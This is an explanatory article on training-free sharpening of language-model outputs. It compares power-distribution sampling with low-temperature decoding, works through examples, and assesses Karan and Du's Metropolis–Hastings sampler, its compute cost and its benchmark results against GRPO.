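# Training-free sharpening of a language model's output distribution

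## What does it mean to sharpen a model's output distribution?

Training-free sharpening is a group of techniques for getting better responses out of a language model without altering the model or supplying correct answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and a program then draws one response at random according to those probabilities. Sharpening changes the draw so that responses the model scores highly come up more often and others come up less often.

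The techniques drew attention after Karan and Du (2025) reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a sampler of this kind nearly matched reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a model to reason better, and beat it on some tasks. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the base model, and its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. A base model may already have been trained to follow instructions, as Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, one of the three models that Karan and Du sharpened, had been.

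### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end marker.

The chain rule of probability turns these small choices into the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response y with m tokens,

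p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Each factor is a number the model has already computed, so scoring a finished response takes little extra computation. But the product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. Karan and Du found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, wrote about 600 tokens on average for a competition problem. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the whole response would have a probability of only 0.0024. For this reason people usually work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied.

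Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that this maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole response. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to a single certain ending. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a response with probability 0.3, missing the one with probability 0.4.

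Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, where each token has a segment as long as its probability and the dart selects the token whose segment it hits. Repeating this for each token gives an exact draw from the distribution over whole responses, so a response with probability 0.4 appears in 40% of runs.

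### How the likeliest answer can lose

Suppose a model is asked "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" and replies with just a price. The correct answer is $50. The model's probabilities are 0.40 for $50, 0.30 for $48 (which adds 20% of $40 back on), 0.20 for $32 (which takes off another 20%), and 0.10 for $60. Although $50 is the most probable answer, plain sampling returns one of the three wrong prices 60% of the time.

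*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation. One remedy is to square all four probabilities and rescale them to sum to one, a simple example of the power distribution. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. This calculation raises the probability of $50 from 40% to 53% without using any facts about shirts or discounts.

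Sharpening can improve accuracy substantially on real problems. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 competition mathematics problems and measured 66.8% accuracy when the model generated one answer, and 79.2% when a sampler used sixteen candidates to approximate a power distribution.

### The definition, and what "training-free" rules out

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of sharpening as any process that tilts the base model toward responses with a higher self-reward, meaning a score computed from the model alone. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response. Others are the length-adjusted log-probability, some measure of the model's confidence, or the model's own grade when prompted to judge the response.

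One way to write the tilt is to multiply p(y | x) by exp(r(y)/β), where r is the self-reward, and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β means a stronger tilt, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring response. If r is the log-probability, the extra factor is p(y | x) raised to the power 1/β, so the tilted distribution is proportional to p(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. When β is 1, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, as in the shirt example.

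This definition also covers training, and Huang and colleagues mostly analyse fine-tuning a model on its own best-scoring responses, so that later responses are sharp at the first attempt. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for keeping the parameters fixed and changing only how responses are drawn. Karan and Du call their sampler "training-free, dataset-free, and verifier-free". That excludes weight updates, labelled answers, and any outside judge of quality, whether a separate reward model or a program that checks results. It still allows any number of extra samples, as well as likelihoods or grades from the same model. The extra computation must be repeated for every query.

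The choice of settings is a grey area, because Karan and Du used labelled answers to choose the exponent. They compared the accuracy of several exponents on a benchmark and settled on 4. The labels probably helped only a little, since accuracy barely changed for exponents above 2.

### Several attempts at one question

Accuracy with one sample is called pass@1, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability C, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − C)ᵏ. In the shirt example, pass@1 is 40% and pass@4 is 87%.

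C is unknown in practice, and replacing it with a measured pass@1 in that formula gives a biased estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew n samples per problem (n = 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k). The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong.

A high pass@k only helps someone who can tell which sample is right. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of choosing samples with an oracle that already knows the tests. Best-of-N replaces the oracle with a score, drawing N responses and returning the one that scores highest. With a self-reward as the score, this is about the simplest sharpening method. Chen and colleagues tried it on Codex-S, an early code-writing model. A single sample solved 37.7% of their problems. With 100 samples to choose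 from, selecting the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and selecting with the oracle solved 77.5%. Selecting by the model's own score therefore gave about a sixth of the oracle's improvement over a single sample. Ranking by total instead of average log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

Majority vote, or self-consistency, needs no score. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write out its reasoning many times and returned the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

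### Tokens, trajectories and answers

Once a model writes out its working, it matters a good deal what one sharpens. A complete response, with its reasoning and its final answer, is a trajectory. Suppose the model now has four trajectories available for the shirt:

- "20% off means dividing by 0.8", which reaches $50, with probability 0.2
- "Let P be the old price, so 0.8P = 40", which reaches $50, with probability 0.2
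- "Let F be a fifth of the old price, so 4F = 40", which reaches $50, with probability 0.2
- "20% of $40 is $8, so add it back", which reaches $48, with probability 0.4

The most probable answer is $50, at 60%, but the most probable single trajectory is the wrong one. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities therefore gives different results depending on whether it is done for each choice of token, for whole trajectories, or for final answers after adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that reach them.

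| What one squares and rescales | Chance of $50 | Chance of $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain sampling) | 60% | 40% |
| Each token choice | 45% | 55% |
| Whole trajectories | 43% | 57% |
| Final answers | 69% | 31% |

In the token row, the opening ("20%" or "Let") is one choice and the rest of the response is another. Squaring and renormalizing changes the probabilities of the openings from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. After "20%", the probability of the correct continuation falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Both continuations after "Let" are correct, so the total for $50 is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.2, or 45%. For trajectories, the squared probabilities of the three correct responses add up to 0.12, against 0.16 for the wrong one. For answers, the squared probabilities are 0.36 for $50 and 0.16 for the wrong answer.

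Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens the distribution over each next token, while the power distribution is usually defined over whole trajectories. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, use an example with three moderately likely correct paths and one highly likely wrong path to explain how sharpening over trajectories can turn a right consensus into a wrong one. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, go further and argue that the trajectory is the wrong thing to sharpen for reasoning. They propose sharpening the distribution over answers, where each answer's probability is summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it. In the limit, this leaves only the answer with the highest total probability, which is the answer a majority vote tries to find by counting.

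Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trajectory, which lowered PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from 74.4% with a plain count to 59.9%. Most of that loss seems to come from length, because every extra token lowers a trajectory's probability. Correcting the weights for length brought the score back to 74.1%, which is still no better than a plain count.

Answer-level methods need a way to tell whether two responses agree. This is easy for numbers but hard for programs or proofs, since two correct programs may not share a line. Arzhantsev and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this problem. It generates a single answer whose tokens are likely under several sampled lines of reasoning at once.

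### The rival method and the tests

Training-free sharpening is usually compared with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A program checks each response to a training question, and training adjusts the weights to make responses that pass more likely. The algorithm most often used is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's mean and spread. A question provides no training signal if every response in the group earns the same reward. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain from this training is itself sharpening.

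Four benchmarks recur in these comparisons:

- MATH500 is a random selection of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH test set.
- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced, has 164 hand-written programming problems, with 7.7 unit tests each on average.
- GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and most papers use its 198-question Diamond subset.
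- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues pool the 2024 and 2025 contests and still have only 60 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 1.7 points.

### Why sharpening can reveal a capability but not create one

Sharpening can improve a model without outside help, even though processing the model's own outputs cannot create information about the right answer that the model lacked. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Huang and colleagues accept it and attribute the gain to computation. Scoring a given response takes one pass through the model, but finding the highest-scoring response means searching a set that grows exponentially with length. They show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method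 is known. A model can therefore contain "hidden knowledge", meaning that it would score a good response highly but rarely produces it. Extra computation can find such a response.

Sharpening only helps if the self-reward tracks correctness, which has to be tested empirically. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini's correct solutions to competition problems had noticeably higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on easier questions and found length-corrected probabilities so similar that they concluded the model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones well. The two studies used different models, tasks and scores, so their findings don't contradict each other, but neither justifies assuming that a new model's more likely solutions are more often correct.

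Sharpening does harm when the model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one. If the two probabilities in the first shirt example were swapped, so that $48 had 0.40 and the correct price, $50, had 0.30, squaring would raise the wrong price to 53%, and a larger exponent would raise it further. Sharpening is also limited by coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to good responses. If a model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, one will almost certainly not appear among sixteen candidates, or even sixteen thousand, so a rule for choosing among them would have no correct proof to select.

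## How does low temperature differ from a power of the distribution?

Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice in turn, while the power distribution sharpens complete responses. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. The resulting distributions can differ even when a model writes only two tokens.

### The two formulas

Let s be the prompt plus the text written so far, and let v be a candidate for the next token. At temperature τ, a program draws v with probability

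p_τ(v | s) = p(v | s)^(1/τ) / Σ_w p(w | s)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were, and a lower one moves probability toward the tokens that already had the most. In practice the program divides the model's raw token scores by τ before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect and costs almost nothing.

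The power distribution with exponent α gives a complete response y the probability

P_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z, with Z = Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^α,

where x is the prompt and the sum Z runs over every possible response. If the base model makes one response twice as probable as another, the power distribution makes it four times as probable at α = 2 and sixteen times at α = 4. An exponent of 1 gives back the base model.

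Setting τ = 1/α makes the comparison fair because it gives both formulas the same exponent. For example, a model's first token might be a with probability 0.40 or b with probability 0.60. Only one continuation can follow a, while three equally likely ones can follow b. The model therefore has one response with probability 0.40 and three with probability 0.20 each.

At α = 2, the power distribution squares the four response probabilities, giving 0.16 for the response that starts with a and 0.04 for each of the others. These add up to 0.28, so a comes first with probability 0.16/0.28, or 0.571. Temperature 1/2 squares the two token probabilities instead, giving 0.16 and 0.36, and a comes first with probability 0.16/0.52, or 0.308.

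| Exponent α | Temperature 1/α | Chance of a, power distribution | Chance of a, low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.571 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.842 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0.988 | 0.038 |

The two columns move in opposite directions from the start. Under the power distribution, each extra unit of α doubles the odds of a against b, because the response that starts with a is twice as probable as any single response that starts with b. Under low temperature, each extra unit multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.60, or two thirds.

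Karan and Du use a similar two-token example. The probabilities in their preprint add up to only 0.90, but their conclusion still holds because rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would multiply all the weights they compare by the same factor.

### The power of a sum and the sum of powers

Karan and Du prove that the two methods differ by working out what the power distribution implies for a single next token. Call everything that could follow v, up to the end of the response, a future f. The model's probability for v is a sum over futures, because the chance of writing v next is the total chance of writing v followed by anything at all:

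p(v | s) = Σ_f p(v, f | s).

Low temperature raises this total to the power α. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to the power α first and then adds up the responses that continue with v. The text already written contributes the same factor to every candidate, so it cancels. Before rescaling, the weights on v are

- low temperature: ( Σ_f p(v, f | s) )^α
- power distribution: Σ_f p(v, f | s)^α

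For b at α = 2, the power of the sum is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20)² = 0.36, and the sum of the powers is 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12. For a, which has one future, both are 0.16. In slides for a conference talk, Karan and Du describe low temperature as averaging the future paths and then sharpening, and power sampling as sharpening them and then averaging.

Low temperature differs from the power distribution because it rescales the probabilities at every step. When the low-temperature probabilities of all the tokens in a response are multiplied together, the numerators give p(y | x)^α, the same as in the power distribution. But each step has its own denominator, which is small when the model's probability is spread over several tokens. After b, the three continuations have probability 1/3 each, and their squares add up to 1/3. Dividing by 1/3 triples the probability of every response that goes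 through b, which cancels the penalty those responses would otherwise get for being individually unlikely. The power distribution has only one denominator, Z, which is the same for all responses.

The two methods agree in special cases. They give the same result on the last token, where there are no continuations left to sum over (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Power Sampling*). They also agree throughout a response of fixed length if no token affects the ones after it, as in a series of independent coin tosses. In language, earlier tokens do affect later ones, and the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token sequences (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026, *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*).

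Suppose a model gives a fixed stock reply 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it writes an explanation, choosing between two equally likely synonyms at twenty points, which gives about a million equally likely wordings. Temperature 1/2 cuts the probability of the stock reply to about 0.01%, while the power distribution with α = 2 raises it to 99%.

### What happens as the exponent grows

As the exponent grows, the power distribution concentrates all its probability on the most probable complete response, if there is only one. In the two-token example, that response starts with a. As the temperature approaches zero, per-token sampling becomes greedy decoding, which chooses b first and so misses the most probable response. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih et al., 2023) had already made this observation and called per-token temperature "myopic" because it handles one position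 at a time.

Lowering the temperature can change the ranking of responses well before the temperature reaches zero. At temperature 1/4, the response starting with a has probability 0.165 and each of the other three has 0.278, so the base model's most likely response has become the least likely of the four.

Low temperature can even make the output as a whole more random. The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, which for four responses is at most 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The base model in the example has an entropy of 1.92 bits. The power distribution with α = 2 lowers this to 1.66, but temperature 1/2 raises it to 1.99, because it takes probability from the most likely response. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) contains a similar case, a toy model with a two-word vocabulary whose output entropy falls, then rises, then falls again as the temperature goes down.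 By contrast, raising the probabilities of whole sequences to a growing power only lowers the entropy.

Low temperature and the power distribution favour the same next token when the most probable token also leads to the most predictable futures. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give an example of milder disagreement, in which both methods put less than half of the probability on answers that begin with an uncertain token. Temperature 1/2 leaves 0.308 on those answers, and the power distribution with α = 2 leaves 0.213.

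Karan and Du worked out when the preferences actually reverse, for the simplest kind of case. Let one token have probability ε and a single future, and let another have probability ε′ spread evenly over N futures. The power distribution favours the token with one future, and low temperature the other, whenever

ε′ / N^(1 − 1/α) < ε < ε′.

With ε = 0.40, ε′ = 0.60 and N = 3, the left-hand side is 0.346 at α = 2, so the condition holds. At α = 1.5 it is 0.416, so the condition fails and both methods give b the higher probability. The condition begins to hold at α ≈ 1.58.

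### The lookahead factor

Ji and colleagues turned the comparison into an exact identity. By the chain rule, the probability of writing v and then f is p(v | s) × p(f | s, v). Raising this to the power α and adding over the futures lets p(v | s)^α come outside the sum, because it is the same for all of them. What remains inside is the lookahead factor,

ζ(v) = Σ_f p(f | s, v)^α,

and the power distribution's probability for the next token is

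P_α(v | s) = p(v | s)^α ζ(v) / Σ_w p(w | s)^α ζ(w).

Without ζ, this is the temperature formula. Sampling from the power distribution is therefore low-temperature sampling with one correction per candidate token, ζ, which depends only on what could come after that token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) calls ζ the "twist".

In the example, ζ(a) is 1, because the only future after a has probability 1. At α = 2, ζ(b) is 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3. The corrected weights are 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 for a and 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 for b. After normalization, the probability of a is again 0.571. At α = 4, ζ(b) is 1/27, and the same calculation gives 0.842 for a.

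At α = 2, the factor ζ(v) is the probability that two continuations drawn independently after v are identical. One can sample from the power distribution with α = 2 by drawing two complete responses, keeping them if they match word for word, and otherwise discarding both and starting again. One can sample at temperature 1/2 by drawing pairs of next tokens until the two tokens in a pair match, then moving to the next position. Once a pair matches on b, the temperature procedure keeps b, however many draws the later tokens need. The power procedure discards two thirds of the pairs that match on b, because they differ at the next token, but keeps every pair that matches on a.

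The matching procedure is exact but impractical for real text, since two long responses almost never coincide. Computing ζ directly is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 600 tokens still to write, the sum covers more than 10^2800 futures. But ζ equals the average of p(f | s, v)^(α−1) over futures drawn from the base model, so Ji and colleagues estimate it from a few samples.

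In the example, no positive temperature can reproduce the power distribution. Temperature keeps the tokens in their original order, so a, which starts at 0.40, can never rise above one half, but the power distribution gives it 0.571. More elaborate rules also fail if they use only the next-token probabilities. Suppose a still has probability 0.40 and b 0.60, but a now leads to four equally likely futures and b to one. At α = 2, the power distribution then gives a only 0.10. A rule based only on the next-token probabilities would give a the same value in both cases, so it cannot match both 0.571 and 0.10. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, conclude more generally that no efficient token-by-token approximation can reproduce the power distribution without information about the possible continuations.

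### Measuring how scattered the futures are

Tomihari and Sato also identified exactly what the lookahead factor measures. The Rényi entropy of order α of a distribution q is

H_α(q) = (1 / (1 − α)) × log Σ_z q(z)^α.

Like Shannon entropy, which it approaches as α approaches 1, it is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads out. Larger values of α make it depend more on the most probable outcomes. The sum inside the logarithm is the lookahead factor when q is the distribution over futures after v, so

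ζ(v) = exp( −(α − 1) × H_α(futures after v) ).

exp(H_α) can be read as an effective number of futures. It is 1 after a and 3 after b, for every α. The lookahead factor is this number raised to the power −(α − 1), so for b it is 1/3 at α = 2 and 1/27 at α = 4. Unlikely futures add little to the effective number. If a token had eleven futures, one with probability 0.90 and ten with probability 0.01 each, the effective number at α = 2 would be only 1.23.

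From this Tomihari and Sato derive the size of the disagreement between any two candidate tokens. Divide the odds of a against b under the power distribution by the same odds under low temperature, and the result is

exp( (α − 1) × (H_α(futures after b) − H_α(futures after a)) ).

At α = 2 in the example, the odds of a over b are 4/3 under the power distribution and 4/9 under low temperature. The ratio of these odds is 3, which equals the effective number of futures after b divided by the effective number after a. This formula holds for any pair of tokens, whereas Karan and Du's condition covered only the two extremes, a token with one future and a token with evenly spread futures.

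The entropy is calculated over exact token strings, so it can be high because the model spreads probability over different arguments or over different wordings of the same argument. The million wordings of the explanation above might all make the same argument, but the power distribution would still treat them as a million separate continuations.

### Why this might help with reasoning

In a long solution, a few early choices often determine whether the rest works out. Karan and Du call these "pivotal tokens" and argue that a bad one can look attractive in isolation. Asked to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model might open with "Try" more often than with "Factor". "Factor" leads almost inevitably to (x − 2)(x − 3), whereas "Try" could lead to many trial values, none especially likely. Low temperature would make "Try" even more likely. The power distribution would discount "Try" because its probability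 is spread over many continuations, and could end up favoring "Factor", as it favored a in the two-token example.

Karan and Du describe this as an implicit bias toward planning. The word fits to the extent that the probability of each token now depends on what can follow it. They also cite Li, Karan and Chen (2025), who found a strong correlation between sharp pivotal moments and reasoning failures. This correlation is a reason to think early choices matter a great deal. But the argument also depends on the better choice usually being the one with the more predictable continuation, and the correlation is not evidence for that.

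Every quantity in the formulas is a probability under the base model, and none of them measures whether a response is correct. The lookahead factor measures how concentrated future trajectories are, although Ji and colleagues say it captures their quality. If the response starting with a were a mistake, like the most probable trajectory in the shirt example, the figures in the table would stay the same, and the power distribution would still raise its chance from 40% to 84% at α = 4.

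*When are likely answers right?* (2026) compares sequence probability with correctness across a range of models, benchmarks and decoding methods. More probable responses were often more correct, but the strength of this relationship depended on the task, the model and the method. Methods that target the power distribution often produced responses that were both more probable and more correct than those from low-temperature sampling.

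## How does the 2025 Markov chain sampler work, and what did it show?

Sampling directly from the power distribution is infeasible for text of any useful length, because Z and the lookahead factor both require summing over too many continuations.

The matching procedure from the previous section doesn't require computing either sum, but at α = 4 it would have to draw the same response four times in a row. Even if every token had a probability of 0.99, the next three draws would all match a given 600-token response only about once in 70 million tries.

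Karan and Du turned instead to Metropolis–Hastings, a method that physicists devised in the 1950s for the same difficulty. It works when one can calculate how much more probable one outcome is than another, even if the probability of each is out of reach. The power distribution meets that condition. For two responses y and y′, the ratio of their probabilities is

P_α(y′ | x) / P_α(y | x) = ( p(y′ | x) / p(y | x) )^α,

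because both have the same Z and it cancels. The base model supplies everything on the right-hand side.

### Accepting and rejecting

The method starts from some response and changes it repeatedly. At each step, a program proposes a replacement y′ for the current response y, drawing it from a proposal distribution q(y′ | y) that the designer is free to choose. The program accepts the replacement with probability

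A = min{ 1, [P_α(y′ | x) / P_α(y | x)] × [q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y)] },

and otherwise keeps y for another step. The first ratio favours responses with more probability under the target. The second compensates for the proposal's own preferences, since a response that q produces very often would otherwise turn up too often in the results.

The two-token example from the previous section illustrates the rule. The base model gives probability 0.40 to the one response starting with *a* and 0.20 to each of the three responses starting with *b*. At α = 2, the power distribution gives the *a* response 4/7 and each *b* response 1/7. Suppose the program proposes replacements by drawing responses from the unmodified base model.

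- From a to one particular b response, the target ratio is (0.20/0.40)² = 0.25 and the proposal ratio is 0.40/0.20 = 2. The program accepts with probability 0.5.
- From that b response to a, the two ratios are 4 and 0.5. Their product is 2, so the program always accepts.

These probabilities leave the power distribution unchanged. If the current response is drawn from that distribution, the probability of moving from a to a given b response is 4/7 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.057, and the probability of the opposite move is 1/7 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.057. The same is true of the other two b responses, and moves between any two b responses are equally likely in either direction. So a keeps its share of 4/7, or 0.571.

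A chain that starts elsewhere moves toward that share, and each step closes 70% of the remaining gap. If the first response comes from the base model, it is *a* 40% of the time. The share rises to 52% after one step, 55.6% after two, and 56.7% after three.

Zhou and colleagues give two conditions for the chain to converge eventually. It must be able to get from any response to any other, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. Both conditions hold for text if the program sometimes redraws the whole response and the proposal gives every token some probability. But they don't guarantee fast convergence. The number of steps before the samples come close to the target, called the mixing time, can grow exponentially with the length of the text, and Talwar and colleagues argue that the sampler does not come close to the target at practical compute budgets.

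### The algorithm

Redrawing a whole solution at every step would be wasteful, since one good argument would have to compete against a stream of unrelated attempts. Karan and Du's sampler keeps the beginning of the current text and rewrites the rest. It also builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072. For mathematics and the other reasoning tasks they used α = 4 and the following procedure:

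1. Extend the text by 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a cut point uniformly at random anywhere in the text so far, including earlier blocks.
3. Keep the tokens before the cut and regenerate everything after it, again at temperature 1/4.
4. Compute A for the new version, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and switch to the new version if the number is no greater than A.
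5. After ten such proposals, fix the result as the starting text for the next block, and go back to the first step unless the response has ended.

The blocks give the chain a reasonable starting point. After each extension, the sampler targets the power distribution over texts of the current length, so it has already worked through a series of shorter versions of the problem by the time the response is complete. These intermediate targets don't account for what comes after the current block. With one-token blocks, token a's share in the two-token example would be 0.308 under the first target, the same as in low-temperature sampling, and 0.571 under the second. Cut points must therefore be able to fall in earlier blocks.

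The temperature of the proposals equals 1/α, which makes the acceptance rule simpler than it looks. Sampling at that temperature already raises each token's probability to the power α, so these powers cancel against the ones in the target. Only the denominators of the temperature formula are left. Write D(s) = Σ_w p(w | s)^α for the denominator after text s. The acceptance probability is then

A = min{ 1, product of D along the new ending / product of D along the old ending }.

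When the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, D is close to 1. When it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, D at α = 4 is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. So if a new ending has one more even split than the old one and their D values otherwise match, the program accepts it one time in eight. The sampler therefore tends to keep endings in which the model puts most of its probability on a single token at most steps.

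In the two-token example at α = 2, D is 1 after a and 1/3 after b. With proposals at temperature 1/2, the sampler therefore accepts a move from a response starting with a to one starting with b with probability 1/3, and always accepts the reverse move. The rates differ from those for plain proposals, but the probability of a is again 4/7 at equilibrium.

Zhou and colleagues use a proof to illustrate a weakness of uniform cuts. If the model chooses between two strategies near the beginning, only a cut at or before that choice can change it. Suppose the choice comes at the 20th token of a 679-token solution. Of the forty proposals over four blocks, about two on average would cut early enough to change the strategy, one of them during the first block. The other thirty-eight would rework the details of the strategy the model already had.

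### Where the idea came from

Most of the sampler's components were already in use. Statisticians had long reached difficult target distributions by moving samples through a series of intermediate ones, as in Radford Neal's annealed importance sampling (1998). The cut-and-rewrite step appeared in *QUEST* (2024), which cuts a machine translation at a random point, generates a new continuation, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. *QUEST* aims for translations that an outside quality measure rates highly, while Karan and Du needed only the model's own probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also samples from targets defined over whole texts, but it extends many partial responses at once and learns functions that predict how promising each one is.

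### What it costs

Every proposal generates text, and the program discards much of it. When the text is k blocks long, a uniform cut falls in the middle on average, so a proposal regenerates about kB/2 tokens, where B is the block size. With N proposals per block and a final length of T tokens, there are T/B blocks and the total is

N × (B/2) × (1 + 2 + … + T/B) = N·T·(T + B)/(4B) ≈ N·T²/(4B).

Dividing by T gives the number of tokens generated relative to writing the answer once, about N·T/(4B). In Karan and Du's experiments, solutions to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens. With N = 10 and B = 192, the multiplier is 10 × 679 / 768, or 8.84, which is the figure they report.

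That figure is probably too low, because the approximation drops a term that matters when an answer spans only a few blocks. A 679-token answer needs four blocks, and the full sum is 10 × (96 + 192 + 288 + 384) = 9,600 tokens, about 14 times the length of the answer. The initial drafts of the blocks add roughly another 679 tokens.

For longer answers the approximation is good, but the cost becomes the problem. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of tokens. With ten proposals per block of 192 tokens, the full sum gives:

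| Length of the answer | Tokens generated by proposals | Multiple of the answer's length |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 9,600 | 12.5 |
| 1,536 | 34,560 | 22.5 |
| 3,072 | 130,560 | 42.5 |
| 30,720 | 12.4 million | 402.5 |

Larger blocks would reduce the total, but each extension would be a bigger jump, and the chain would need more proposals to recover from a bad one. The proposals must also run one after another, because each starts from the outcome of the last. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead grows many responses in parallel and reports sampling 7 to 40 times faster.

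Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of questions with the sampler takes about as much text generation as one pass of GRPO through a training set of the same size, if GRPO draws eight responses per question. They add that GRPO usually requires more, since it typically draws sixteen responses and uses a training set larger than MATH500. The comparison favours sampling for someone with a few hundred questions. However, the sampler multiplies the generation needed for every question, while a model that has already been trained needs only the usual amount.

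### The claim about reinforcement learning

Karan and Du presented the work in a talk at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They write in the abstract that the improvements from sampling "nearly match and even outperform those from RL" on various single-shot tasks. In their slides, they describe single-shot reasoning as "on par with RL" and report that the improvement does not reduce variety or worsen results over several attempts.

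"Single-shot" means that the sampler submits one response per question for grading. It may generate and reject dozens of versions first, whereas the GRPO model generates its answer once. The claim is therefore about the accuracy of the final response, and the two methods use very different amounts of computation at inference to produce it.

Karan and Du tested the sampler on three open models: two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters each and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. For comparison, they trained a version of each with GRPO on the MATH training problems. This training covered problems like those in MATH500 but not programming or science questions. A fourth test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 everyday requests, such as for help with an email or a film review. A GPT-4-turbo model judges each response against one from GPT-4-turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length.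 The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
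| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

The phrase "nearly match" fairly describes the two Qwen models' results on mathematics. On MATH500, power sampling scored more than 20 points above plain sampling and 3.7 and 3.4 points below GRPO. On HumanEval, it scored 3.6 and 6.1 points above GRPO. GRPO had trained only on mathematics, so the HumanEval result shows that sampling carries over to programming better than mathematical training does, but not how sampling would compare with GRPO trained on programming problems.

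### How much of the gain comes from temperature

Most of power sampling's gain over plain sampling, a weak baseline, comes from lowering the temperature, which needs no Markov chain. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling gained 25.2 points. Lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of them, and the accept-and-reject procedure added the other 5.8 at roughly ten times the compute. Across the three models and the three tests that have correct answers, low temperature supplied about two thirds of the total gain.

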